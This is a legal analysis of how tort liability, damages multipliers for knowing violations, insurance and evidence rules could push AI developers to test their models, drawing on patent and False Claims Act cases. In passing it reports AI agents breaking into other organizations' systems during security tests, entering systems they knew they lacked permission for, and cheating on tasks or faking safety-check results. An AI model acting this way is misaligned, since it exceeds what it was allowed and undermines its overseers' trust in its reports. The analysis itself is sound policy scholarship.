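The Constitution is a serious obstacle to punitive damages as large as those in Weil's example, which are 200 times the compensation. The Supreme Court reads the Due Process Clause as forbidding grossly excessive punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the plaintiff's harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Treble damages add only twice the compensation, and the Court has treated the long history of double and treble damages statutes as a guide to what is reasonable.

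Weil points out that some precedents allow high ratios of punitive to actual damages. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and explained that the potential harm considered in its earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit. Weil told AXRP that courts are unlikely to adopt his plan on their own, and that a statute might satisfy due process by giving companies notice. Notice would prevent unfair surprise, but it would not clearly overcome the objection in *Philip Morris* to punishing a defendant for harm to people who aren't part of the lawsuit.

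Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also raises the constitutional problem and adds several practical ones. Small accidents that reveal catastrophic risks may be hard to identify. Courts would have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, so awards would vary widely and leave out much of the available information. Developers would receive an indirect and noisy signal about what to fix, and might decide that spending on a strong legal team is less risky than spending on safety.

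Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of the risk. A jury would estimate it after seeing how a particular system failed, while a regulator must decide earlier and also work out what developers should do. He thinks jury errors would matter little as long as they were not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect on average.

That last reply holds only for a developer that could pay the highest awards. If a jury is equally likely to award $1 billion or $39 billion, the average is $20 billion. A developer that can pay at most $20 billion expects to lose $10.5 billion, so the uncertainty removes almost half of the deterrent.

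Developers might also learn to prevent small incidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil designed the formula to discourage this. If a developer halves the compensable harm but N stays the same, punitive damages per dollar of harm double, so the total punitive damages do not change. A developer could avoid them only by eliminating small incidents completely, a possibility that worries Weil.

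The formula has this effect only if CT is the harm the developer could have expected in advance. Weil suggests that courts could estimate CT by adding up the harm the system has actually done. A developer with a one-in-ten chance of causing any compensable harm would then pay N only one time in ten. To correct for this, a court would have to multiply the award by ten, by the same logic as the 1/p multiplier. The clinical trial award would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion, which many developers could not pay.

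The plan therefore depends on small accidents, which Weil calls warning shots, being much more common than catastrophes. He calculates that if there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but if there are only 10, they can cover harms up to ten times that amount. If the largest insurable amount is Trout's figure of $20 billion, the limits would be $20 trillion and $200 billion, and a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 would fall between them. Nobody knows the true ratio. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the plan would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

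### Government as insurer of last resort

Trout would make developers pay before any accident. Under his plan, every developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to buy indemnity from the government, which would act as insurer of last resort. The US government already has a similar role for terrorism and nuclear accidents.

A government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters. It would then survey experts, including the developers, about how likely each disaster was, and use their answers to set a fee for each training run. To encourage honesty, the agency would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents as a group predicted. In theory, a respondent who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too. Developers would still want to understate the risk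 to lower their fees, so the agency could ignore a company's own answers when setting that company's fee. The revenue would help pay for safety research.

The fee would not depend on what a plaintiff could prove about a developer's knowledge, so a company would have less reason to keep bad test results out of its files. The fee would work less well if it were based mostly on computing power, as it might be under Trout's recommendation. He makes a similar criticism of the fees for nuclear plants, which rose with a plant's power output and so gave operators no reason to take more care.

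Weil rejects the nuclear precedent because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability. Victims can still be paid quickly under a cap, but it leaves the largest accidents out of the operators' calculations. Trout's fee partly answers this objection by charging for those accidents in advance. Oxford Law Blogs describes an alternative in which the other frontier companies would jointly owe whatever a bankrupt developer could not pay. Rivals would then have a reason to monitor one another, though even their combined assets would not cover a loss of $16 trillion.

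### Insurance for willful acts and multiplied damages

Ordinary liability insurance could make more money available to pay damages, but a finding that the developer acted willfully may eliminate that coverage. Section 533 of California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying for a loss that the insured caused by a willful act. California courts apply it to harm that the insured intended or expected, and generally not to recklessness. If a developer released a model with a known hazard, its coverage might depend on how certain the harm was.

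States also disagree about whether a company may insure itself against punitive damages. California's Supreme Court refused to allow it in *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999), even though the insurer had turned down a settlement that would have avoided the award. New York's highest court took the same view in *Home Insurance v. American Home Products* (1990), a dispute over a punitive award against a drug maker. But Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Whalen v. On-Deck* (1986) that state policy does not forbid such insurance. A state's treatment of statutory multiples may depend on whether its courts regard them as punishment. Many policies also exclude the multiplied part of an award.

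A ban on insurance preserves the deterrent for a rich developer, which must pay the multiplied damages itself, but it can leave the victims of a small developer worse off. Suppose a startup with $50 million in assets and a $200 million insurance policy causes $150 million of harm. If a court finds the startup negligent, the insurer pays the victims in full. If the court finds that it acted willfully and trebles the damages, the victims are owed $450 million, but the insurer may refuse to pay anything, in which case they would collect at most $50 million. The startup's owners have more to fear from a finding of willfulness, but the victims' lawyers have a reason not to prove what the company knew.

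Where insurance covers multiplied damages, the deterrent has to work through the premium. An insurer that checks its customers' safety practices and prices policies accordingly can still encourage care. Trout's 2025 article cites studies of environmental liability which found that firms unable to pay for accidents take less care, and that compulsory insurance can help. But it also describes critics' examples of insurers that encouraged customers to hide information or go through box-checking exercises to avoid liability. Such insurers would make the testing problem worse.

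Wider liability also raises the price of insurance. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could harm the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth.

### Competition between developers

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, came to doubt that inability to pay is the main reason large developers underinvest in safety. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He gives more weight to the race for market share. Safety research is expensive, its results help rivals, and the leaders of these companies believe that the first to build much more capable AI will gain an enormous advantage. If a developer could lose its place in that race by delaying,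 even damages it could afford might not persuade it to wait.

Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026) uses an economic model to show that competition can also encourage safety. In the model, one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer service chatbot. The supplier first chooses how much to spend on safety training. Each business then negotiates a fee for access, decides how much safety training to add, and chooses how much to sell. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the business is fined or its reputation suffers.

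In the model, a business's cost per unit of sales is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here k is the amount of safety data that the business adds and n is the amount the supplier used. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the supplier's general data is less useful to each business than the business's own data. The constant b is the part of accident costs that more data can reduce, β determines how quickly data reduces that part, and a covers all other costs.

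The competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, who then spend more too. The supplier, whose position is closest to a frontier developer's, may spend too little because its safety training benefits every business that uses the model, and it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. More competition also reduces profits, which can lower safety spending overall.

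Tsoy finds that audits that enforce a minimum level of safety never reduce total safety investment, although very strict requirements could drive the supplier out of the market or lead businesses to stop using the model. Higher fines for accidents raise b, and the amount of safety data a business wants grows in proportion to b^(1/(1+β)). If β is 1, trebling b increases that amount by about 73% and reduces accidents by about 42%. Penalties have diminishing returns, and they also cut profits.

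New liability for the supplier has a similar effect if it falls mostly on accidents that safety training can prevent. If it falls mostly on other accidents, it makes the whole business less profitable and can reduce safety investment. Moving existing liability from the businesses to the supplier changes only the fees, which rise to cover it.

These results support penalties for common, preventable accidents, but they are little evidence for or against a knowledge trigger. The model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. It also leaves out the race to release first, which is the part of competition that most concerns Trout. Finally, it assumes that everyone knows how much a given amount of training will improve safety, so no company in the model can gain by avoiding a test.

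### Whether tort law is too slow

Lawsuits take years, and frontier developers release new models every few months. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) therefore treats tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. According to Weil, the paper argues that judges may develop the rules too slowly to keep up with the technology, and that reckless or overconfident developers may press on despite the risk of liability.

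Weil agrees that judges could be too slow, so he wants legislatures to act. A statute could set the rules before the first accident, and developers would respond to the damages they expected. To address overconfidence among developers, he proposes compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company that underestimated its risks would have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover the model before releasing it.

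This reply works better for strict liability than for a multiplier triggered by knowledge. A statute can set the multiple at three immediately, but developers would not know how much ignorance protected them until courts decided what counts as knowledge. In patent law, the Supreme Court was still revising the test for increased damages in 2016, 180 years after Congress made the increase discretionary.

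Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, now criticizes tort liability more strongly, calling it "actively perverse" in certain respects. He is especially troubled that society relies so heavily on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own models. He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to investigate and evaluate those risks, so that a developer could not keep a hazard unknown by declining to test for it.

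*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes protecting developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models if they voluntarily obtain certification from private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees. This protection would reduce a developer's legal risk from discovering how customers could misuse a model. It would also reduce the legal risk of leaving the problem unfixed, so the certifier would have to require the developer to fix it.

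## How courts decide what a developer knew

In the model of the developer's choice, testing costs less than staying ignorant once courts multiply damages in slightly more than one in five of the cases lost by developers that did not test. Whether courts would multiply damages that often depends on what they accept as knowledge. The closest law comes from disputes over patents, credit reports and fraud against the government, and each of the leading tests lets some defendants avoid a finding of knowledge.

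### Defenses found after the event

Patent law once imposed a duty to investigate. In *Underwater Devices* (1983), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that a company with actual notice of another's patent had to use due care to find out whether it was infringing. This duty exposed many defendants to enhanced damages and led companies to buy formal opinions from lawyers, according to *The Evolving Landscape of Patent Enforcement* (Schroeder, Carver and Masurovsky, 2017).

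The same court abandoned the duty in *Seagate* (2007) because enforcing it could punish mere negligence. A patent owner now had to prove two things by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one of more likely than not. The first was an objectively high likelihood that the defendant was infringing a valid patent, whatever the defendant believed. The second was that the defendant knew of this risk or that it was too obvious to miss. Under the first requirement, even a deliberate copier could avoid increased damages if its lawyers raised a substantial question about the patent at trial, even one that nobody at the company had thought of when it was selling the product.

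In *Halo*, the Supreme Court rejected a rule that let patent infringers avoid enhanced damages by raising a reasonable defense at trial, even if they had not known of that defense when they infringed. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts generally judge culpability by what the defendant knew when it acted, so an infringer should not escape "solely on the strength of his attorney's ingenuity". The Court also lowered the standard of proof to more likely than not.

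Suppose a developer releases a model that failed a test of its medical advice, and its expert witnesses argue two years later that the test was badly designed. Under a rule like *Seagate*'s, that argument might defeat the multiplier. Under *Halo*, it would help much less unless someone at the company had believed it at the time of release. The defendant in *Halo* could point to such a belief, since one of its engineers had concluded that the patents were invalid before the company continued selling. A developer that tests its model and writes down its reasons for going ahead has similar evidence of good faith, but without testing it would have little to write down.

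The Federal Circuit applied *Halo* strictly in March 2026, in Columbia University's suit against Gen Digital, the company behind Norton antivirus software. The ruling, as quoted in Baker Botts' *Federal Circuit Snapshot Q1 2026* (2026), required the company to show that it had relied on its defenses or known of them at the time, even if they were reasonable. Evidence that Norton's software team "failed to investigate any potential infringement" helped support the jury's finding of willfulness. The court still vacated the award of about $185 million because it included damages for foreign sales, according to IP Update.

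A finding of willfulness does not guarantee multiplied damages. In *SRI v. Cisco* (2021), the Federal Circuit explained that willfulness requires only deliberate infringement, while enhanced damages are for wanton, malicious or bad-faith behavior, as the law firm Finnegan notes. Judges often use nine factors from *Read v. Portec* (1992) to decide on an increase. *The Halo Effect* (Cohen, Victorson and Quirk, 2020) lists all nine. The factors include whether the defendant investigated the patent and formed a good-faith belief that it was not liable, whether it took remedial action, and whether it tried to hide its misconduct.

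Similar factors in an AI case would favor a developer that tested, halved the hazard and disclosed the rest. But in the partial-fix example, the developer stopped testing once the chance of a multiplier on the remaining harm exceeded 7.5%. A developer is unlikely to be confident that the chance is no higher than 7.5% when it depends on how a judge weighs nine factors years later.

### Mistakes about the law

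A company can know all the facts and still misjudge the law. Federal law requires insurers to tell customers when a credit report has led to worse terms. In *Safeco*, an insurer thought this rule did not cover the first rate it offered a new customer. The Supreme Court held that this reading was wrong and that a reckless violation counts as willful. But the Court found that Safeco had not been reckless, because its reading had some basis in the text and neither the appeals courts nor the regulator had warned against it. As the Federal Bar Association (2007) recounts, Safeco avoided liability even though it had clearly violated the statute.

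Some lower courts extended *Safeco*. Two supermarket companies, SuperValu and Safeway, had reported their full retail drug prices to government health programs while offering many customers discounts. There was evidence that the companies believed they had to report the discounted prices and that they tried to hide them. An appeals court held that the companies' beliefs did not matter if someone else could reasonably have read the rule to allow reporting the retail prices. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), holding that under the False Claims Act, a court must ask what the defendant thought when it submitted the claim.

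This difference would matter in the first years of an AI statute. Suppose the statute requires reasonable care, and a developer releases a model that it knows gives dangerous answers to 1% of medical questions. No court has said whether 1% is acceptable. Under *Safeco*, the developer might avoid treble damages until a court ruled on the question. Under *SuperValu*, it could lose that protection if its head of safety had written that the release was illegal. That would be just in that case, but it would give other developers a reason not to ask their safety staff whether a release was legal.

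### Choosing not to know

The Supreme Court's test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech* is stricter than the Federal Circuit's, which had treated deliberate indifference to a known risk as a form of knowledge. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because it required only a known risk rather than a high probability, and only indifference rather than a deliberate effort to avoid the truth.

The developer in the earlier model would avoid a finding of knowledge on both grounds. It thought there was a 20% chance that its AI model was hazardous, which is not a high probability, and it simply never ran the test. Cancelling a scheduled test would look more like an active step, but the developer would count as knowing only if it also believed that the hazard was probably there.

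The same developer would face a much greater risk of liability under the False Claims Act's definition of knowledge. The Supreme Court explained in *SuperValu* that deliberate ignorance means being aware of a substantial risk and intentionally avoiding confirmation. Recklessness is also enough, even if the defendant made no effort to avoid the facts. In the model, a $10 million test could have revealed a hazard with an expected cost to users of $200 million. Skipping that test would be hard to justify if the company's staff had discussed the risk. If nobody had thought about it, the developer might still avoid liability, because this kind of recklessness depends on what the defendant was aware of. *Safeco*'s broader definition, which includes having reason to know the facts, would cover some of those cases.

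| Decision | What the plaintiff must show | Who may escape |
|---|---|---|
| *Seagate* (2007), replaced by *Halo* | An objectively high risk of infringement that was known or obvious | A deliberate infringer whose lawyers later find a reasonable defense |
| *Safeco* (2007) | At least a reckless violation, which requires an objectively unreasonable reading of the law | A company that knows the facts but misreads an unclear law |
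| *Global-Tech* (2011) | Knowledge, or belief that the fact is highly probable plus active steps to avoid confirming it | A company that sees a moderate risk and does nothing to find out more |
| *Halo* (2016) | Egregious conduct, judged by what the defendant knew or had reason to know at the time | A company that acted on a good-faith defense, or had no reason to know |
| *SuperValu* (2023) | Actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or conscious disregard of a serious risk | A company that never thought about the risk |

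Patent law also has a long-running dispute over companies that avoid knowledge as a matter of policy. Many technology companies tell engineers not to read other people's patents, since an infringer that knew of a patent may owe triple damages. In one survey, according to Stanford Law School, 37% of researchers in electronics and software said they had received such an instruction. In *Motiva Patents v. HTC* (2019), the owner of several motion-tracking patents argued that HTC's policy against reading patents was willful blindness. Judge Gilstrap, of the federal court in the Eastern District of Texas, refused to dismiss the claim. At that early stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the decision did not settle whether such a policy proves willfulness.

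A good argument against *Motiva* is that a company that reads no patents has no particular belief about any one of them, so it is hard to say that it thought infringement of a specific patent highly probable. The argument is weaker for a developer that forbids its staff to test for dangerous medical advice, because the ban identifies the hazard. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the company thought the hazard likely.

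Congress has partly protected ignorance in patent cases through section 298 of the patent statute, which bars plaintiffs from using a company's failure to get a lawyer's advice as proof of willfulness. Justice Breyer defended this rule in his concurring opinion in *Halo*. He noted that more than 2.5 million patents were in force, that some firms sent demand letters to tens of thousands of businesses, and that a legal opinion could cost up to $100,000 per patent. He reasoned that if ignoring such a letter risked treble damages, small companies might pay for licenses they did not need or abandon lawful products.

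This reasoning does not apply to AI hazards, because the developer has the model and can test it before anyone is hurt, while its users usually cannot. If an AI statute barred plaintiffs from using a failure to test as evidence of knowledge, as patent law bars them from using a failure to consult a lawyer as evidence of willfulness, they would lose some of the best evidence against a developer that did not test, and developers would lose much of their reason to test.

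### What exactly the developer must have known

Every frontier developer knows that AI models make mistakes. If that general knowledge were enough for treble damages, nearly every harmful release would count as a knowing violation, and the rule would work much like the Clayton Act's automatic trebling. Developers would no longer gain by avoiding tests, but careful developers would pay triple too.

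Patent courts require something more specific. Justice Breyer wrote that knowing about a patent "and nothing more" does not justify enhanced damages. In *Wonderland Switzerland AG v. Evenflo Company, Inc* (2025), Evenflo, a maker of child car seats, admitted that it had known of a competitor's patent. An employee of a sister company had also sent an email warning that one particular Evenflo seat might fall within the patent and asking how to avoid its claims "ingeniously". The trial judge kept the email from the jury. The Federal Circuit ordered a new trial on willfulness because the email showed awareness of a risk from a specific product.

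The closest equivalent for an AI developer is a measured failure rate, such as the share of medical questions to which a particular version of a model gives dangerous answers. This rate is specific enough to act on, and a developer can obtain it before release.

A rule that required knowledge of the actual harm would be much narrower, and would seldom apply to a product with millions of users. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 medical conversations, and users have 10 million such conversations a month, the developer should expect about 100 dangerous answers a month. It can be almost certain that someone will receive one, even though any particular user almost certainly won't. Tort law does not usually treat such statistical certainty as intent. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, recommends limiting intent based on near-certainty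 to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in a limited area. Otherwise a railroad or construction company that expected some accidents over the years would be considered to intend all of them.

A developer may know how often its model fails and still not have acted wrongfully by releasing it. One dangerous answer in 100,000 may be a lower rate than users would get from a search engine or a tired pharmacist. A court would still have to decide whether the developer should have reduced the rate further, which is the ordinary question of liability. The parties would also dispute whether the test matched the injury. If the failed evaluation concerned overdoses and the victim combined two drugs that should never be taken together, the developer would say that it had known of a different hazard.

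### Kinds of proof

Internal test results are likely to be the strongest evidence. *Wonderland* also addresses a common objection to such evidence, which is that it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. The Federal Circuit held that the relevant parts of the email were not hearsay because Wonderland offered them to show that Evenflo had notice of a risk, not to prove that the seat infringed the patent. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff could show a jury a failed evaluation to prove what the developer had been told, even if experts later disagreed about its accuracy.

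Staff warnings can have the same effect, even if they are tentative. The Evenflo email warned only that the seat "might" be affected, but the court still found it clearly relevant to willfulness. That doesn't mean a hedged warning proves willfulness. Judge Reyna, who dissented in part, would have deferred to the trial judge's view that the risk of prejudice and confusion outweighed the email's value. The testers who found GPT-4o's behavior slightly off in 2025 gave a vaguer warning, since they had not identified a specific fault. A message that named the hazard and reached the person who approved the release would be far more damaging.

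A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model about its tests and known weaknesses, is almost enough by itself to prove knowledge, because the company cannot deny that it knew the card's contents at release. But publication also counts in the developer's favor, because it discloses the weaknesses and may serve as a warning. That warning will mean more to a business customer that reads the card than to a person asking a chatbot about a prescription. The most damaging document for the developer would probably be an internal test result worse than the published one. In *SuperValu*, evidence of hidden prices made the companies' claim of an honest mistake hard to believe.

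Incident reports usually arrive after release, so they can show what the developer knew afterward but not what it knew when it decided to release the model. In *Global-Tech*, the maker of the copied fryer went on selling to other retailers after it learned of a patent lawsuit in April 1998, and its knowledge was in doubt only for the period before then. A developer that runs a model on its own servers makes a similar choice each day, because it can change or withdraw the model. People harmed after reports have revealed a hazard therefore have a better claim to multiplied damages than those harmed earlier. If users can download the model and run it themselves, the developer has much less power to act on what it learns.

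An incident at one company can also give others a reason to investigate their own models. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during security tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed. A developer that ignored such news would struggle to claim later that it had no reason to suspect its own models.

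Measurements by outsiders are especially important when multiplied damages depend on what a developer knew, because the developer cannot prevent them by declining to test. Suppose an independent testing company publishes how often different developers' AI agents cheat on the same set of tasks. If one developer's agents cheat in half of all runs and a competitor's in one run out of a hundred, the gap is useful evidence that the first developer could have lowered its rate.

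A plaintiff who relied on these figures would face three difficulties. The developer might say that nobody responsible had seen them, although that would be hard to believe of a widely reported result, and under *Safeco*'s "reason to know" language it might not matter. A result published in December cannot prove what a company knew when it released a model the previous spring. And a general tendency to cheat on tasks in test scenarios may have little to do with the plaintiff's injury. The figures would be much better evidence for a business whose AI agent had faked the results of a safety check than for a patient given the wrong dose.

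Jurors may be less careful about these distinctions than appeals judges. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that a jury may see an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and preventable with better safeguards. If so, an untested developer's chance of facing a multiplier could be higher than the case law suggests.

### Knowledge scattered through a company

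A company knows things only through its people and records, and a large company may have no single person who knows enough. Suppose a safety team finds in a test that a model gives dangerous answers about blood thinners, but believes that few users ask about them. The product team can see that thousands ask every day but hasn't heard about the test, so neither team knows that the model is probably injuring people.

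Courts differ on whose knowledge counts as the company's. The narrowest approach is the identification doctrine, used mainly in Britain and other Commonwealth countries, which counts only what the senior people who direct the company know. American courts more often count what any employee learns on the job. But each employee in the blood thinner example knows only half of the relevant facts, so a plaintiff would need a court to combine their knowledge.

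In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case, a bank had failed to report a customer's repeated withdrawals of more than $10,000 in cash, each made by using several checks at once. The appeals court approved an instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, reasoning that a company should not escape liability by dividing up information. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeals court rejected this approach for the False Claims Act because pooling innocent fragments could make a company liable for fraud when no employee had known that anything was wrong. The second view fits better with *SuperValu*'s focus on what the defendant actually believed, and it would give a developer some reason to keep its safety and product teams apart.

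Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a different approach for companies that use AI to search their own records. A company would count as knowing a fact if it could find it quickly and reliably. Perrier scores each possible method of searching as

(1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ),

where T is the expected time or cost of the search, τ is a reference value that depends on the context, and ε is the total error rate. The company's score for a fact is that of its best method, and it knows the fact if the score passes a threshold set by the legal standard and the stakes.

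For example, suppose the reference time is one hour and one company can find a fact with a six-minute search. If the search has error rates of 5% in retrieving documents, 3% in summarizing them and 2% in checking the summary, and the errors are independent, its total error is about 9.7% and the company's score is about 0.82. A second company that could find the fact only through a month of reading by hand would score at most about 0.001. With a threshold of 0.7, only the first company would count as knowing the fact.

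Perrier suggests that deciding not to run a query that takes little effort could also be evidence of willful blindness. This would matter for frontier developers because they store enormous logs of what their models do and have AI that can read a log in minutes, which makes it much harder to excuse leaving one unread.

But the proposal measures what a company could have known, which is closer to negligence than to knowledge. Under *Global-Tech*, failing to run a query would not be willful blindness unless someone already thought the answer was probably bad. The score also rises when a company improves its search tools, so a developer could lower its legal exposure by leaving its logs disorganized or deleting them. That would shift the incentive to avoid knowledge from testing to record-keeping. The score also mostly concerns information a company already has, so it does little to address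 an expensive test that nobody has run.

AI logs may also contain a model's written reasoning. An agent might write that it lacks permission to enter a system and then enter it. If an employee had written this, a court could attribute the knowledge to the company. But an AI model is not a legal person or an employee, and Perrier notes that it is often unclear whether such reasoning influences what the model does. Until a person reads the log, it is better evidence that the developer could have discovered the problem than that the developer knew about it.

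### Privilege and deleted records

Developers could try to keep test results secret by having lawyers commission the tests. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. A court can make an engineer who knows that a model failed testify to that, even if the engineer's email to the lawyer stays private. In *Wonderland*, the Federal Circuit found no privilege problem with an email that only mentioned a "lawyer letter", and said the trial judge could easily have removed the phrase.

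A separate rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's law firm had a security company investigate, and the bank relied on this rule to withhold the report. A federal judge ordered the bank to hand it over in 2020, concluding that the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. Developers test models before release for ordinary business reasons, so the rule probably would not protect most evaluations either. A lawyer's memo on whether the results made the release illegal has a much stronger claim to protection, but a developer would generally have to give up the privilege to use the memo as proof of good faith.

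Deleting the results is riskier once a lawsuit is likely, but a developer has considerable legal freedom to delete them before then. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to electronic records that a party should have kept because it was in litigation or expected to be. If the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be restored or replaced, the judge can order measures to cure any harm to the other side. The most serious sanctions, such as telling jurors to assume that the records were unfavorable, require proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

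In *Epic Games v. Google*, a judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to keep employees' chat messages, many of which were deleted automatically after 24 hours. He let jurors infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case. But a company will usually face no penalty under the rule on lost evidence if, before any dispute is foreseeable, it adopts a policy of deleting evaluation logs after 30 days. A developer can therefore run tests, act on the results it likes and let the rest be deleted, unless another law requires it to keep records, as some AI bills would.

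### When an agent acts without instructions

All these tests depend on the state of mind of a person or company when it acted, so they are harder to apply when an AI agent takes the harmful step without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's systems during a security test, without direct human instruction. A person who did the same thing deliberately would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But the statute's main offenses require someone to access a computer intentionally or knowingly, or to transmit harmful code knowingly, and no one at OpenAI appears to have chosen Hugging Face as a target.

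Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, who advise companies on criminal investigations, think a case is still possible. They point to a provision on recklessly causing damage and argue that it could be reckless to run a very capable hacking model with deliberately reduced safeguards and some connection to outside networks. No court has yet decided how to measure intent in such a case.

The argument has a gap. The provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby recklessly causes damage, so recklessness about the access is not enough. A developer that carelessly deployed its agents might be reckless about both the access and the damage without having intended any access.

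The two precedents they cite do not quite fill this gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers. The student had meant the program to enter other people's machines but not to cause damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that damaged a car's electronics. Porsche had sent the update deliberately. In both cases a person intended the access and was surprised only by the damage, whereas OpenAI was apparently surprised by the access too.

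If a developer repeated a test under conditions it knew had led its agents to break into other companies' systems, a jury could more easily conclude that it expected and accepted a second intrusion. Even then, the statute would do little to deter developers, because it provides for compensatory damages without a multiple and excludes claims for negligent software design.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe the wider problem that an AI system's autonomy hides the human choices behind it. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and knew nothing about the copying, the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents.

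Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people responsible for it. Courts would infer intent from how strongly the system pursues goals, foresight from its ability to predict consequences, and the level of care from its safety features. They would then map the connections among developers, businesses, users and agents to decide how much blame each deserves.

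The safety features are the most convincing evidence of knowledge of the three, because people chose them. If a developer removed a safeguard before a test, someone decided to do so and can be asked why. A strong drive to complete tasks may be an unplanned result of training, in which case it shows that the system was dangerous but not that anyone knew. Plaintiffs would still need test results, warnings or earlier incidents to prove that the developer knew.

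Knowledge is therefore easier to find in the human decision to run or release the system than in the agent's act. California's suit over the Hugging Face incident takes this approach, since it concerns what OpenAI knew when it chose to run the test. A damages multiplier could likewise apply if the developer knew that its agents tended to exceed their instructions, even if the developer did not intend any particular intrusion.

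Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards before making it, including the risks they considered, the containment measures they relied on and the people who approved it. They say a documented risk analysis can be an effective defense against a claim of recklessness. The same document would prove that the company knew of the risk, so it protects a developer only if the precautions it describes were reasonable.

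## What patent cases, surveys and accident data show

Since the nineteenth century, American courts have generally reserved increased patent damages for infringers who acted willfully, which makes patent law the longest-running test of multiplying damages for knowing violations. Scholars have counted how often courts find willfulness and how much they then add to the damages. They have also asked researchers in science and industry whether anyone has told them not to read patents. Not reading patents is the closest equivalent in patent law to an AI developer's decision not to test. There is much less evidence on whether extra damages prevent accidents, and it comes from outside patent law.

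### How often courts find willfulness

Kimberly Moore, who later became chief judge of the Federal Circuit, studied patent trials from 1983 to 2000. *An Empirical Study* (Sandrik 2021) reports that juries found willfulness in 67.7% of the trials in which they decided the question, and judges in 52.6%. The duty to investigate from *Underwater Devices* applied for nearly all of that period. In that case, the contractor Morrison-Knudsen had turned down a $200,000 license for two patents on laying underwater pipes. It relied on an eight-sentence opinion from an in-house lawyer who was not a patent specialist, and the court made it pay three times the license fee.

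*Willful Patent Infringement and Enhanced Damages After In Re Seagate* (Seaman, 2012) compared 309 trial court decisions from about three years on either side of *Seagate*, which ended the duty to take due care to avoid infringement and required proof of recklessness. The rate of willfulness findings fell from 48.2% to 37.2%, a smaller drop than many lawyers had predicted and just short of statistical significance. The rate fell from 53.9% to 18.5% when judges decided the question at trial, but hardly changed when juries did, going from 60.9% to 61.9%. Seaman suggested that some jurors may not have grasped the difference between carelessness and recklessness. If so, juries might apply much the same standard whichever mental state a legislature wrote into an AI statute.

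Two later studies looked at *Halo*, the 2016 decision that loosened the test. Tripathi's *Halo from the Other Side* (2019) reports that courts found willfulness and awarded enhanced damages more often after the decision. Sandrik criticizes that study because its 158 cases include duplicates and 57 that ended on a motion to dismiss, when a judge considers only whether the complaint is adequate.

Sandrik reviewed more than 7,000 decisions from 2010 to 2020 and found 260 that resolved willfulness on the merits. Courts found willfulness in 53 of 143 cases before *Halo* (37%) and in 76 of 117 afterward (65%).

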